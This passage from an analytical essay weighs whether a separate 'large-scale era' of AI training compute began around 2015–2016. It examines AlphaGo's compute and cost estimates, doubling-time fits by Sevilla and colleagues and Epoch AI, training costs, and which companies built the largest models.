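Even so, this is decent evidence that language models did split into two groups for a while. But the split began with GPT-3 in 2020, nearly five years after AlphaGo. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model. Villalobos and colleagues found most support for the explanation that developers who wanted to beat GPT-3 had to build something at least as big, while everyone else worked on other problems with much smaller models. A difference in resources cannot explain the gap alone, because companies such as Google and Microsoft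 also built many of the models below it.

The gap was already closing when they described it. It had narrowed from one order of magnitude to 0.54 by the end of March 2022, and they expected it to disappear within a couple of years. Some models also fell within the gap but were left out of the dataset. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was not notable enough to include. The 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA and the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM were left out because the dataset kept only the largest model from each paper.

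The gap did not fully carry over to training compute, which also depends on the amount of data. Villalobos and colleagues saw a small gap in compute among language models but not across all models. They also warned that dividing a small dataset by both date and size risked overfitting, so the groups might reflect accidents of the sample. The same warning applies to the large-scale era, where the researchers divided about half as many models in the same two ways.

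A rough count of the models in Epoch AI's current table gives a hint of two peaks in compute around 2020. These are the 85 models from July 2019 to June 2021:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 5 |
| 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 9 |
| 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | 15 |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 7 |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 19 |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 25 |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 3 |

The dip between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP is not very convincing. In a distribution with one peak, models could be equally likely to fall in that row or the row above it. Chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7, in that direction, about 7% of the time. Moving the boundaries between the rows up by half an order of magnitude also makes the dip shallower, changing the counts from 15, 7 and 19 to 15, 9 and 12.

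The dip is also too low to fit the large-scale hypothesis. For this set of models, a Z-score of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is in the row of the table with the most models and more than an order of magnitude above the dip. The 2022 rule would class most of the models above the dip as regular-scale or borderline. The models below it include many small academic projects, including language models trained on WikiText and the Penn Treebank, two standard text collections that are tiny compared with GPT-3's training data. If there were two populations in 2020, the line between them probably separated work on small benchmarks from nearly everything else, including dozens of models that were not flagship projects.

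## How much of the evidence comes from AlphaGo?

The gap between large-scale and ordinary models halved between 2016 and early 2022, perhaps because a few of the earliest large-scale models were exceptionally large. Two of DeepMind's Go programs fit that description. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master (January 2017) used 22 times as much training compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) used about twice as much as Master and remained the largest model in the dataset until August 2021.

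### Five programs in 26 months

Go has far too many possible continuations for a computer to search them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, so the search could concentrate on a small fraction of those continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the first four versions of AlphaGo.

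AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. It had a network that suggested moves, which learned to imitate human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing games and making the choices that led to wins more likely. Another network learned to predict the winner from games that the move-suggesting network had played against itself. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, worked in much the same way but had larger networks.

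AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. It trained first on human games and then on its own. David Silver, who led the project, told an audience in China that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available, Andy Okun reported. AlphaGo Zero used the same method as Master but no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

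| Program | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 1 × 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | under 7 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | October 2017 | 3 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | October 2017 | 3 × 10²³ |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | 3 × 10²² |

These are rough estimates, because DeepMind did not publish totals. The figure for Master is 22 times the 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP that OpenAI estimated for Google's 2016 translation system, which was probably the previous record. If so, AlphaGo Lee used no more than that system did. The upper figure for AlphaGo Fan is the value of the 2022 study's trend line for large-scale models when the program appeared, and the lower one comes from counting operations.

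### Paying for the data

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives enough detail to count the operations in the 40-day run. The program played 29 million games against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, each needing one pass through the network. At about 200 moves a game, that makes 9.3 trillion passes. The network had 40 blocks of two layers, and one pass takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Playing the games therefore took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

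Learning from the games took far less compute. The network trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion in total. Training on each position takes as much compute as three forward passes, counting the backward pass. The total is about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so playing the games took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them. AlphaZero's hardware was similarly unbalanced. It used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (TPUs) to play games and 64 second-generation ones to train the network.

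Training on a fixed dataset doesn't require compute to generate the data. People had already written the text that GPT-3 learned from, so nearly all the compute in its training run went into learning. The same was largely true of AlphaGo Fan, whose networks learned from about seven billion positions, counting repeats, slightly more than AlphaGo Zero. The main change by 2017 was that each position took more compute to produce.

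Self-play also let DeepMind choose how much compute to use, almost independently of the network. Doubling the number of simulations per move would nearly double the total without adding parameters or training examples. The work was easy to spread over many chips because each game can run separately. According to OpenAI, training runs from 2014 to 2016 had gained little from more than 10 to 100 graphics chips, because splitting each batch of data among more chips brought diminishing returns.

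DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first version beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none after three days of training. *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), an independent analysis of DeepMind's paper, calculated that about 2,000 TPUs must have been playing games during that run, and DeepMind's Aja Huang confirmed the number. The second version had a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days. It used about 12 times the compute over 13 times as long, so it probably ran on about the same number of chips. DeepMind could have stopped at the first version, which was already superhuman and used about a twelfth of the compute. When Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaZero two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, they wrote that they had not reproduced the longer run.

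If the 2022 study had counted only the learning, its sorting rule would have classed AlphaGo Zero as regular-scale. The model's compute would have been 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about seven times the average for notable models of its time and roughly 0.6 standard deviations above the trend. There is a good case for counting the games too, since DeepMind had to pay for them and the network could not have learned without them. But then the figure measures something different from the compute of a model trained on existing text or images.

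### From a 3.4-month doubling to almost none

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, or about a tenfold increase each year, came from 15 systems. The largest was AlphaGo Zero. Only two of the 15, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, belonged to the AlphaGo series, but they came at the end, where they had the most influence on the slope. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, described the result as growth in the largest experiment of each year, with a 300,000-fold increase in compute from start to end.

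Multiplying AlexNet's compute by 300,000 gives about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. This is less than half the estimate based on counting its games, but within the factor of two to three that OpenAI allowed for error.

The growth then slowed sharply. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) compared OpenAI's trend with the largest runs published since. The record had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have required a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's compute every 3.4 months until April 2021 instead gives more than 2,000 times the compute of GPT-3.

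Readers of Lyzhov's post disagreed about how much compute AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had used. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the record roughly on trend, assumed that 600 versions of the program had each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs. Lyzhov thought this misread an ambiguous sentence in DeepMind's announcement, and calculated 2 × 10²³ FLOP from the later paper. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several, and put the total at 6 × 10²² FLOP, one-fortieth of the earlier estimate.

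The date when AlphaGo Zero lost the record for training compute depends on the estimate of its compute. Lyzhov's estimate was about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-3 broke the record in May 2020 with 1.5 times as much. The estimate in the 2022 dataset is slightly above GPT-3's compute, so AlphaGo Zero held the record for another 15 months. With either estimate, the largest training run grew very little for about three years.

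### One trend that slowed, or two mixed together

To compare their two explanations for the stall, a single trend that slowed or two trends that OpenAI had fitted with one line, Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at AlphaZero:

| Period | Group | Models | Start and end of line (FLOP) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²¹ | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
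| To Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) |
| To Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 7 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²³ | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| From Dec 2017 | All | 62 | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²³ | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| From Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 47 | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²² | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
| From Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 15 | 1 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| Full period | All | 93 | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
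| Full period | Regular-scale | 72 | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²² | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |
| Full period | Large-scale | 19 | 4 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²³ | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

The data run from AlexNet in September 2012 to February 2022, except that the large-scale group starts with AlphaGo Fan in late 2015. One starting value in the table is a correction. The study lists the first large-scale line as starting at 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is less than AlexNet used three years earlier. That figure appears to come from extending the line back to 2012. At the date of AlphaGo Fan, the line is at about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

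For all models, the doubling time is 3.7 months in the first period and 4.5 in the second, but 5.7 when both periods are fitted together. The combined figure is longer than either because the second period's line starts at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, below the 1 × 10²¹ where the first ends. The two lines rise by 8.3 orders of magnitude in total. Subtracting the drop of 1.3 between them leaves a rise of seven over nine and a half years, which gives a doubling time of about 4.9 months. The rest of the difference arises because the line for the full period starts higher than the first line and ends slightly lower than the second.

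A single trend that slowed in 2017 would bend there without dropping. The two-trend explanation is that large-scale models cause the drop because they appear only late in the first period and pull up the end of its line. If that is the only cause, the drop should disappear when large-scale models and other models have separate lines.

Both lines still drop. The regular-scale line drops fivefold, from 1 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10¹⁹, which could be chance because the drop is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The large-scale line drops thirtyfold, from 3 × 10²³ to 1 × 10²². This drop is more than three times its standard error, even assuming that large-scale models scatter around their line by 0.45 OOMs, which is near the upper end of the range in the full-period fit.

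Training compute for the large-scale models doubled every three months until AlphaGo Zero, dropped sharply, then doubled about every nine months. The overall doubling time of about ten months therefore does not describe growth in either period. At least four of the seven early models were probably AlphaGo programs, so the three-month doubling mostly reflects how quickly DeepMind scaled up AlphaGo.

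Sevilla and colleagues preferred the two-trend explanation partly because it "seems to better predict developments after 2017". They argued that a single trend could not account for the stall Lyzhov had found. But that stall was in the largest training runs, whereas the single trend describes all notable models, whose compute kept doubling every 4.5 months. The intervals before and after 2017 overlap widely for all models but not at all for large-scale models. The two-trend explanation therefore also requires a slowdown, a sharper one among the large-scale models, which it leaves unexplained.

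### Exceptions among the large models

After the study came out, another reader suggested a third explanation, that Master and Zero were exceptions even among large-scale models because DeepMind had been willing to use far more compute on Go than anyone had used on anything else. The two programs made growth look steep in 2018, when they were near the end of the data, but slow by 2022, when they were in the first half of the large-scale era. Jaime Sevilla was sympathetic and replied that including them did not change the median slope in the regression on all models but made the result much noisier.

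AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each used roughly 15 times as much compute as the large-scale trend line predicts for their dates. By a rough calculation, these two models, out of 19, account for about two thirds of the variance around the line. Leaving them out would shorten the doubling time from 10.7 months to about nine. The fit to large-scale models from December 2017 onward, which excludes both, gives a similar doubling time of 8.7 months.

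Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, there is still a gap between the two groups. The large-scale line was 2.7 orders of magnitude above the regular-scale line at the start of 2018 and 1.3 above it by early 2022, an average of 2.0. But applying the sorting rule to a single bell-shaped population with the scatter of those years would produce a gap of about 2.2. The remaining gap therefore looks like what the rule would produce even if there were no separate large-scale group.

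Sevilla and colleagues also tried removing the two programs from a separate fit to record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier model:

| Record-setting models | Number | Start and end of line (FLOP) | Doubling time in months | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | 7 | 6 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 | 0.81 |
| 2016–2022, with Master and Zero | 7 | 4 × 10²¹ to 1 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 | 0.66 |
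| 2016–2022, without them | 9 | 1 × 10²¹ to 1 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 | 0.93 |

Removing two models raises the number of records from seven to nine because later models that were smaller than those two now count as records. AlphaZero and GPT-3 are probably among the additions. The nine records lie much closer to a straight line than the original seven.

According to the study's text, the records double only once a year when Master and Zero are included, which is "noticeably slower" than before 2016, but this table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months. The ends of the line imply a little over nine months, so the table is probably right and the text overstates the slowdown. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months. For the fit without the two programs, the study gives an interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months with a median of 7.6. The upper limit must be a misprint, since it is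 below the median. The matching interval for the slope suggests that the correct limit is above ten months.

Excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, records by this measure grew about as fast after 2016 as before. There is still a jump in level, from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the end of the earlier line to 1 × 10²¹ FLOP at the start of the later one. Sevilla and colleagues took this jump as support for a break around September 2015, but cautioned that outliers tend to dominate trends in records.

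In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred trend for the largest models. It called them "non-central examples of modern machine learning", because most of their compute went into simulating games. It also found that they "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. The first reason is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on answers the models generate themselves, but including the two programs would still distort the trend.

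### The starting date without Master and Zero

Training runs outside the AlphaGo series also became much larger in 2016. In 2014 and 2015, the largest of these in OpenAI's analysis included Oxford's VGG image network and Microsoft's ResNet, at about 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and Baidu's speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, at 2.6 × 10¹⁹. Google published three larger projects in autumn 2016. The Xception image network used 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an automated search for network designs used 1.9 × 10²¹, and the translation system used 6.9 × 10²¹.

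The translation figure is partly a guess. OpenAI had hardware details only for a smaller research run, which used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The production system trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once, while the research run went through its data ten times. OpenAI therefore multiplied the research run's compute by 32, the geometric middle of a range from 10 to 100. If the guess is far too high, the architecture search was the largest of the three, and Master may have beaten the previous record by a factor of nearly 80 instead of 22.

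We can use either Google project to see how records would have grown without AlphaGo. The table shows the average doubling time from AlexNet to each project, and from that project to GPT-3. It also includes AlphaGo Zero for comparison, using OpenAI's estimate of its compute.

| Largest run | Date | Doubling time from AlexNet | Doubling time to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | November 2016 | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
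| Translation system | September 2016 | 3.5 months | 8.0 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3.4 months | 27 months |

Without any AlphaGo program, the record still doubled about every four months until late 2016, so AlphaGo Zero alone did not create OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. But the near-total stall that Lyzhov found depends almost entirely on starting from AlphaGo Zero. Starting from the Google projects instead, the growth rate still falls, by anywhere from a little to half, depending on the guess about translation.

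The hypothesis dates the large-scale era from late 2015 because of AlphaGo Fan, but how unusual that program's training compute was depends on which estimate is right. The trend line for the period's large-scale models implies that it used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 70 times as much as VGG a year earlier. Counting operations gives a much lower estimate, since learning from seven billion positions would take only about 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP even with AlphaGo Lee's larger networks. The self-play games add little, because AlphaGo Fan's network chose their moves without a search.

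At that lower figure, AlphaGo Fan used about ten times as much compute as VGG. A compute record that doubles every four months grows almost tenfold in the 13 months between them, so AlphaGo Fan would have been on the existing trend for the largest models. At the higher figure, it used about seven times as much compute as that trend would imply, which would be a real jump, but one made by a single program.

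The year 2016 has better support as a starting date because several projects on different problems reached the new scale within months of each other. But all of them came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. Their compute was also close to what one would expect from the growth in record training runs since AlexNet, so they could equally be the end of a period of rapid growth that began in 2012 and slowed after 2016.

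## Did companies change how much they were willing to spend?

Sevilla and colleagues thought the large-scale trend began because companies became willing to pay far more for a few flagship projects. They cited outside estimates, which they called rough, of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These estimates fall by about 87% in three years, so they do not fit well with a lasting rise in budgets.

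### Three prices for one training run

The $35 million figure comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), and is the price of repeating DeepMind's experiment on rented chips. In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. At 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, those games would take 1,595 machines 72 hours. Each machine had four of Google's TPU chips, for a total of 6,380. Google's cloud service charged $6.50 an hour for a TPU, so the three-day run would have cost about $3 million. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, which brings the total to $35 million.

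The chip count is probably too high. The independent analysis *AlphaGo Zero* used nearly the same inputs but counted one chip per machine, and got about 2,000, which DeepMind's Aja Huang confirmed. With 2,000 chips, the rental price falls to about $11 million. GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and chips became roughly twice as cost-effective between the two projects. That accounts for most of the remaining difference between $11 million and $4.6 million, so spending on flagship projects may not have fallen much.

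Rental prices also include the cloud provider's profit, which Google does not pay on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) instead charges each training run for the share of the chips' working life that it used up:

cost ≈ training compute ÷ (peak speed per dollar × utilisation × working life)

An Nvidia V100 running at 35% utilisation performs about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP over a two-year working life. Training GPT-3 therefore used up the equivalent of 114 V100s, which Epoch AI valued at $1.1 million. Using the average price trend for graphics chips instead of the V100's own price gives $700,000. By the same trend, AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, less than a twentieth of the figure Sevilla and colleagues cited.

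The third price is the cost of buying the chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that a first-generation TPU cost Google about $5,500, or $11,000 including its share of servers and networking. If AlphaGo Zero ran on 2,000 of them, the hardware cost $22 million. Forty days is about 5.5% of a two-year working life, so the run used up about $1.2 million of the hardware's value, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

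DeepMind's project cost Google $22 million if Google bought the chips for it, or $1.2 million if Google already had them for other work. The difference is usually large. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and the training cost $40 million.

Cottier and colleagues expected their training cost estimates to be right within a factor of three or four for graphics chips and five for TPUs. They could check very few of the estimates against known spending. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3, they estimated $1.5 million with their rental method and $700,000 with their method based on hardware wear, while the training logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million.

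A company's budget for a model also covers more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total compute, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. In the four projects they studied closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. Hardware for the whole development of GPT-3 cost about $4 million, close to the $4.6 million that Sevilla and colleagues cited for training alone.

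### From $30 to $30,000

In its 2023 report, Epoch AI estimated costs for 124 notable systems published between 2009 and 2022. It fitted trends once with average chip prices and once with the prices of the Nvidia chips that developers reported using. The large-scale group consisted of the systems from the 2022 study plus five newer ones, which Epoch AI again chose by looking at the plot.

| Systems | Prices used | Number | Growth in OOMs per year (90% interval) | Growth per year |
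|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Average for graphics chips | 124 | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 3.2 times |
| All | Actual Nvidia chips | 48 | 0.44 (0.34–0.52) | 2.8 times |
| Large-scale | Average for graphics chips | 25 | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 1.6 times |
| Large-scale | Actual Nvidia chips | 6 | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 1.6 times |

Costs for large-scale systems grew more slowly, just as their compute did. The cost trend is not separate evidence about budgets, because the main method divides each system's compute by a smooth price trend, so any jump in compute becomes a jump in estimated cost. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute. Compute for all systems rose by 0.7 OOMs a year, while the compute that a dollar could buy rose by only 0.12 OOMs a year.

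According to Epoch AI's fitted lines, a typical notable system cost about $30 to train in October 2015, and a large-scale one about $30,000. Although that is a thousandfold difference, $30,000 was a negligible expense for Google. Even its 2016 translation system, the most expensive in the Nvidia sample until GPT-3, cost about $300,000. Breaking the earlier trend therefore required a reason to use more compute, but little change to a company's budget.

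By mid-2022, the trend line for all systems had reached $80,000 and the line for large-scale systems $1 million. AlphaGo Zero had cost about 5,000 times the all-systems trend for its date, while Google's language model PaLM, at $3.2 million, cost about 50 times that trend in 2022. Spending on the largest projects had become less unusual because spending on ordinary ones had risen.

Cottier and colleagues found faster growth when they defined the largest models as those in the top ten by compute when they were released. The cost of training these models rose by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs based on rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

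They also tried selecting models by their distance above the overall compute trend, much as the 2022 study did. This excluded many earlier models and produced a flatter cost trend, so the selection method explains some of the apparently slow growth in large-scale spending. But their data start in October 2015, a date they took from the 2022 study, so they cannot show whether spending jumped then.

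### Whose models were they?

Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) names 48 systems from Epoch AI's cost data, 26 of them published by February 2022, when the 2022 study ends. These are models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, so the list differs somewhat from the study's large-scale group. For example, it leaves out AlphaGo Fan and AlphaZero. Sorted by developer, the 26 are:

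| Developer | Dec 2015–2018 | 2019–Feb 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Facebook | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nvidia, alone or with Microsoft | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Baidu, Naver, AI21 Labs and Inspur | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 10 | 16 | 26 |

Google, DeepMind and OpenAI trained 17 of the 26 systems, or about two thirds. Sevilla and colleagues considered five of the 26 borderline, and leaving those out does not change the share.

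The concentration was greatest at the start. All seven large models on the list from 2016 and 2017, the first two full years of the supposed era, came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. The main exception is Libratus, Carnegie Mellon's poker program, which Sevilla and colleagues counted as borderline.

By 2021, many more organizations were training the largest models. Four of that year's seven very large models came from companies other than Google, DeepMind and OpenAI: Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, Inspur in China, and Microsoft and Nvidia working together. Without Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, the data would still include very large models in 2021, but almost none in 2016 and 2017.

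This concentration also makes the trend less certain than its error bars suggest. Sevilla and colleagues treated each model as a separate observation when they resampled their data. But one team at DeepMind built the whole AlphaGo series, so its programs are closer to repeated results of one decision than to independent observations. Resampling by developer would probably give wider intervals.

Two of the six largest models in the two years before AlphaGo were Oxford University's VGG networks, but no university led any of the 26 projects on the later list. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise found that governments and academia held a shrinking share of AI computing power. This supports the idea that corporate money sustained the largest runs, but it does not show that budgets jumped in 2015, because Google and Microsoft had already trained some of the largest models before then.

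### Publicity, products and research

Sevilla and colleagues suggested different reasons for the spending on different projects. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar attracted a lot of media attention, which might have justified their cost. AlphaGo was the subject of a documentary, and AlphaStar played in public competitions. OpenAI could earn money directly from GPT-3 by selling access to it. Google's translation system had an obvious use in a product people already relied on.

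Some projects were mainly speculative research. Google, for example, used a great deal of compute to test whether a program could design neural networks, which was part of a researcher's job. OPT-175B was an attempt to reproduce another lab's result.

Seeking publicity and seeking revenue lead to different patterns of spending. A company gains less publicity from beating the Go champion a second time, so spending on such a project can stop once it succeeds. A product that brings in revenue gives both its developer and competitors a reason to train larger models. If publicity drove the first large models and products drove the later ones, the 2022 study's trend line combines two kinds of project that have little in common except their size.

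There is not enough evidence to tell whether companies changed how much they were willing to spend. Sevilla and colleagues asked whether companies expected much larger returns from large-scale projects, and whether AlphaGo was unique, but left both questions open.

### Growth inside each company

If companies suddenly changed their spending, their own largest models should show a break. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate trends for three developers, using models that ranked among the ten largest their developer had released so far:

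| Developer | Data from | Growth per year to May 2024 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 4.9 times | 3.8–6.1 (90%) |
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5.3 times | 2.5–10.2 (90%) |
| Meta | July 2015 | 7.1 times | 4.8–10.1 (80%) |

The Google DeepMind figures combine models from Google and DeepMind, including those from before the company merged its two AI labs in 2023. Only these figures go back far enough to test for a change around 2015, because Meta's begin that year and OpenAI's begin later.

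OpenAI's estimated growth rate depends on which models are counted as flagships. Compute for its main GPT models alone grew by a factor of 10.9 a year, twice the rate for its top models as a whole. But that estimate is based on only five models, and its uncertainty interval runs from 4 to 63.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared a single trend with two alternatives, a change in growth rate and a jump in level:

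| Trend | BIC | Cross-validation error | Best date for the break (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trend | 186.2 | 1.37 | none |
| Change in growth rate | 160.1 | 1.42 | January 2018 (July 2017–May 2021) |
| Jump in level | 152.5 | 1.50 | January 2018 (June 2017–January 2021) |

The BIC (lower is better) strongly favoured a jump, and did so in every resampled dataset. Epoch AI also used cross-validation to test how well each trend predicts models it was not fitted to. It fitted each trend to nine tenths of the models, measured the error on the rest, and repeated this until every tenth had been left out once. The single trend did slightly better, though the differences were small compared with their uncertainty. Epoch AI therefore kept the single trend.

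One possible reason for the disagreement is that the BIC treats every model as independent evidence. If a company publishes several versions of the same large project close together, they can look like a jump in the trend. A trend with a jump then fits those models closely without predicting others any better.

Even if the jump is real, it doesn't support the hypothesis. The best estimate of its date is just after AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so it is probably a fall from their level rather than the start of higher spending. The test therefore provides no evidence of a jump in 2015, but it may have been unable to detect one, because Epoch AI required at least ten models on either side of a break and the data may have held too few earlier models from Google.

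### Was the compute already there?

Epoch AI tentatively suggested another explanation for the growth before 2018 and the slowdown afterward. In the early 2010s, researchers trained models with far less compute than they had available. When they found that deep learning worked better at larger scale, they could expand quickly by using more of the chips that companies already had. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed.

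Under this explanation, companies would have let researchers use more and more of their existing hardware until there was little left to spare, and only then had to pay the full cost of buying more. Training runs could therefore have grown without a jump in budgets, and the large projects of 2016 would be the end of that growth. A typical model in 2015 cost $30 to train, which fits this account well because it shows how far researchers could expand before money became a serious limit.

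The timing also fits. Google's translation system used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016, close to the suggested limit. Epoch AI dates the slowdown in the largest models to 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

A fixed limit of 10²² FLOP is less convincing, because the number of chips needed to reach it kept falling. Using the chip speeds that Cottier and colleagues list and assuming 30% utilisation, we can calculate how many it would take to finish such a run in 30 days:

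| Nvidia chip | Released | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1,600 |
| P100 | 2016 | 680 |
| V100 | 2018 | 100 |

In 2015 a run of this size would have taken a large share of most companies' graphics chips. By 2018 it needed only about a hundred of the newest chips. A lasting slowdown therefore requires a limit on the size of runs that rises as chips improve, such as a limit on how many chips engineers can connect and keep working together.

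AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used well over 10²² FLOP in 2017, but they are not strong evidence against the explanation, because their self-play games, unlike language model training, did not need a tightly connected cluster of chips that constantly exchange results.

There is no public record of how busy the companies' chips were. If Google's TPUs would otherwise have sat unused, AlphaGo Zero cost little more than electricity. If they would have served search or translation, its managers gave up something valuable, and the project looks more like a deliberate increase in spending. The public evidence is not enough to tell which was the case, and Epoch AI wrote that it was not confident in the explanation.

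### What could have slowed the largest models

Sevilla and colleagues suggested four causes for slower growth after 2016: a chip shortage, engineering difficulties, limited budgets and secrecy. Some fit the dates better than others.

The chip shortage was real, but it came too late to have started the slowdown. In 2021, graphics chips sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times their recommended price, and Nvidia struggled to supply its best data-center chips.

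An engineering explanation fits the dates better. Around 2019 and 2020, the largest projects shifted from games to language models, which developers had to divide among many chips. Mistakes were also expensive to fix. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

That decision also suggests that budgets mattered, at least at OpenAI in 2020, but a fixed ceiling on spending is harder to believe. Sevilla and colleagues noted that OpenAI had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, enough for about a hundred training runs at their figure for GPT-3's cost, although the credits also had to pay for experiments and other models. The cost of the largest models then rose from about $1 million for GPT-3 to $40 million for GPT-4 three years later, so companies soon raised any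 ceiling they had.

Secrecy could distort the count of developers as well as the growth rate, because a company that published little would seem to have spent little. Researchers can't measure this distortion from a database of published models.

### When a few companies are enough

Large training runs could be a separate regime even if only a few developers do them. Two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, but airliners are still a different class of aircraft from light planes. They have their own customers, factories and costs, and the class would survive if one of the manufacturers left. Similarly, a few companies' choices can form a regime in AI training if other companies have reasons to make the same choices and keep making them after the first projects end.

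By that standard, the evidence from 2016 and 2017 looks weak. Nearly all the large projects belonged to one corporate group, their purposes had little in common, and the most expensive ones used a method that few others adopted at that scale. If Google had made different decisions, those years might have had no visible cluster of large models.

The evidence that companies became willing to spend more is much stronger from about 2020. GPT-3 gave companies a product they could sell and a competitor to surpass, and developers in several countries built rivals within 18 months. Spending also continued beyond the original group. The cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, by Poleg's calculation from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending at Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, is growing fourfold a year.

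## Does the break appear when "largest" is defined differently?

Under the 2022 sorting rule, a model is large-scale if it used much more compute than the average notable model of its time. "Largest" could also mean that a model set a compute record, came close to the record, ranked in the top ten or passed a fixed amount of compute. If a large-scale era began in late 2015, it should be visible under more than one of these definitions.

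### What one extreme run does to each definition

Each definition sets a compute threshold for new models. AlphaGo Master is a good test of how stable these thresholds are because, by the 2022 estimates, it used over 20 times as much compute as any earlier model. The table shows how much it would have raised each threshold in January 2017, using Epoch AI's current estimates for the other models. The Z-score threshold is calculated from models published between October 2015 and September 2017.

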